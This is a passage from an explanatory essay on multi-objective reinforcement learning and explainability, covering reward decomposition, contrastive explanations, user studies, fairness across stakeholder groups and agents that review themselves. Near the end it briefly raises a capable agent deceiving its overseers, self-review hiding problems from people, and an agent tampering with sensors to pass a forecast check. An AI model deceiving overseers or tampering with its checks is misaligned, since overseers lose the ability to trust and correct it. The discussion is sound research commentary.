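The first kind doesn't need deferral. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents on a fixed sum of several types of reward but had them keep a separate estimate for each type:

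Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. The agent chooses the action with the highest total across reward types, so the designer has settled the trade-off between them before learning begins. An overseer can still compare two actions one type of reward at a time.

Suppose the factory agent slows the line down. Compared with running it fast, the agent expects to gain 12 points from spoiling fewer goods, 9 from worker safety and 2 from reduced wear, and to lose 15 from lower output and 1 from extra heating. When there are many such reasons, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation". They first select the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages total 16, so spoiling fewer goods isn't enough alone,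 but with worker safety it makes 21. They then add the fewest disadvantages that show why every selected advantage was needed. Lower output is sufficient here, because its 15 points exceed the 12 from spoiling fewer goods.

These estimates can mislead if they don't all describe the same future. An earlier method trained each one as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. In a small gridworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stopped just below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the run ended, collecting neither the treasure nor any gold. The separate estimates showed why. Taking the treasure would end the run, so the agent expected to do better by waiting. One estimate was based on fetching gold later, and another on taking the treasure later.

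Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the next action a⁺ with the highest total and using it to update every estimate:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

The estimates provably converge to the correct values in tasks small enough for the agent to store them in a table. Reward decomposition is also used in practice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds it to a broad class of learning algorithms to help designers find out why an agent isn't learning properly.

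### What another trade-off would have produced

The second kind of explanation needs estimates for other policies. For example, the bus agent in the earlier case had learned only full express. For the morning shift, reward decomposition compares an express bus, at (10, 6), with a basic one, at (5, 4), but both pairs assume an express evening, so the comparison leaves out the morning express plan. An overseer would need a coverage set or something similar to see such alternatives in a long task.

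A program with a good model of the environment can compute the alternatives on request. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a program that does this for a robot that drives through a building and tries to be quick, avoid collisions and not intrude on people. The robot's planner minimizes a weighted sum with fixed weights. To explain the chosen route, the program looks, for each objective, for a Pareto-optimal route that does better on it by a set amount. It then tells the user how much worse that route would be on other objectives, for example that it would save five minutes but lead to 0.4 more collisions on average. In an experiment, these explanations made people significantly better at judging whether the robot had chosen the best route for their preferences.

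So this kind of explanation doesn't strictly need deferral either, if someone has a model of the environment and time to compute the alternatives. An agent that has learned only by trial and error has to learn those alternatives in advance or train again to find them.

### Do explanations by component help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. They predicted its target each time, then saw what it did. One group received no explanation. Another saw bars showing the agent's estimate for each type of reward, a third saw maps of what those estimates were most sensitive to, and the fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent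 made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The two groups that saw reward bars wrote better descriptions than the two that didn't (p = 0.012), although only the group with both explanations differed significantly from the group with none. The bars also showed a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies, because its estimates still reflected the random moves it had made in training. Only eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this flaw.

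The bars didn't clearly help people predict what the agent would do. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At one decision point, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanation did best, apparently because some people had too much information to process.

Anderson and colleagues had counted each prediction as either right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, reanalysed the data with partial credit, so that guessing the agent's second choice counted for more than guessing its last. They still found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.59 when they scored guesses by rank, and 0.87 by estimated value). Some decisions were so easy or so hard that nearly everyone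 scored alike, which could have hidden a modest effect.

Reward bars seem to help people recognize an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants which of two rewards an agent cared about more, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. In both a driving task (127 usable participants) and the game Pacman (159), people who saw still images with reward bars did significantly better than people who watched video clips without them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since participants could almost read the answer off the chart. Their agents also used the earlier training method that had failed in the gridworld, so the bars showed the numbers behind each choice, but those numbers weren't necessarily good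 forecasts.

Recognizing an agent's priorities is probably more useful than predicting its actions to an overseer who suspects an unwanted trade-off. But if she can't predict its actions, she may not foresee where the same priorities will cause trouble next. None of these experiments asked people to diagnose a fault and choose among the three repairs.

### Who is responsible for the trade-off?

Hayes and colleagues object that single-objective methods shift responsibility for trade-offs from the people with a stake in the outcome to the developer. Vamplew and colleagues go further and call it a moral imperative for designers to make agents reviewable, because engineers shouldn't settle trade-offs whose consequences other people bear.

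This is a good argument for letting the factory owner choose, but a weaker one for having her choose after training. Before training, she could tell the engineers how many spoiled goods she would accept for an extra hour's output, and take responsibility for that number. Deferral helps if her circumstances change after the engineers have left, or if she chooses better after seeing the results, though the evidence from radiotherapy on this is mixed. Deferral could also make it harder to tell who is responsible. A developer who supplied only policies that make the factory noisy could tell the neighbours that the owner had picked one.

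An overseer can choose only among objectives that somebody has listed. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on aligning AI with many people's values, requires the list to include everything that any stakeholder considers relevant. This would be hard, because most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and most research uses two to four. One psychological theory of basic human values would need ten. The review cycle allows people to add a missing objective later, but the neighbours may lose sleep for a long time before anyone who can change the system listens to them.

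### Groups that disagree

The same paper discusses how to handle stakeholders who want different things. One option is to give each group its own objective and combine the results with a utility function designed to be fair. Suppose three groups rate policy A at 9, 9 and 0, and policy B at 5 each. A has the higher average, 6 against 5. A generalized Gini function sorts each policy's ratings from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5, so B ranks higher.

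But someone has to choose those weights too. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A wins by 5.4 to 5. Deferring the trade-off between objectives leaves people with a trade-off between groups, which may be just as hard. They could instead vote on the finished policies, but that takes time and has the usual problems of voting systems. For example, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

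In the most ambitious version, the objectives are shared values such as safety and output. Each group has its own utility function over them, and a fair function combines the groups' scores. With a coverage set, the agent could adapt when any group changed its preferences. In 2024, Vamplew and his co-authors knew of no agent that did all this, but they considered PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from a diverse set of people, an important step towards one.

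More recent work suggests that such data may not be enough. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) modelled the preferences in PRISM and a second dataset as a shared part plus a part for each person. Adding the individual parts did not reliably improve predictions of people's preferences. The method did find individual differences planted in artificial data, so it can detect them in at least some conditions. People may still disagree in ways that these datasets or this model don't capture. But a developer who built personal utility functions this way could end up giving everyone much the same policy.

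### When the agent reviews itself

In the review-and-adjust proposal, the overseer can be a person, the agent itself or another AI. Researchers have built a small version in which the agent oversees itself. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 agent that learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies, follows one, and watches how a user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologizes, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them. The agent makes only the first of the three repairs.

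*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general framework in which the agent uses signals such as facial expressions and tone of voice, so users rarely have to give explicit feedback. One suggested formula changes the preference for each objective in proportion to the strength of the user's reaction and to the gap between the reward achieved and an ideal one. The agent could then move in small steps to neighbouring policies, which would seem less erratic to the user but would make large corrections slow. The paper reports no experiments, and the full cycle with all three repairs also remains a proposal.

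The framework assumes that the agent can tell which objective caused a reaction. Someone who frowns at a cleaning robot may be bothered by its noise or by a spot it missed, or may just have read bad news. Harland and colleagues hope that reactions will sometimes point to objectives nobody had listed. They acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after it has done something unwanted, and that self-review could hide problems from people.

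Self-review also weakens the argument about responsibility, because the people who bear the consequences no longer choose the policy. They have to trust the agent's interpretation of their reactions.

Agents become harder to trust as they become more capable. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might be motivated to deceive its overseers and very good at it, or might reason in ways too complex for people to follow. They still think attempting oversight is better than not trying, and they expect an agent with several objectives to be more transparent than an agent with one.

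Separate objectives give overseers an extra check, because they can compare the agent's forecast for each objective with what the sensors later record. With a single total, errors in the forecasts for different objectives may cancel out. An agent that could tamper with the sensors would still pass this check.
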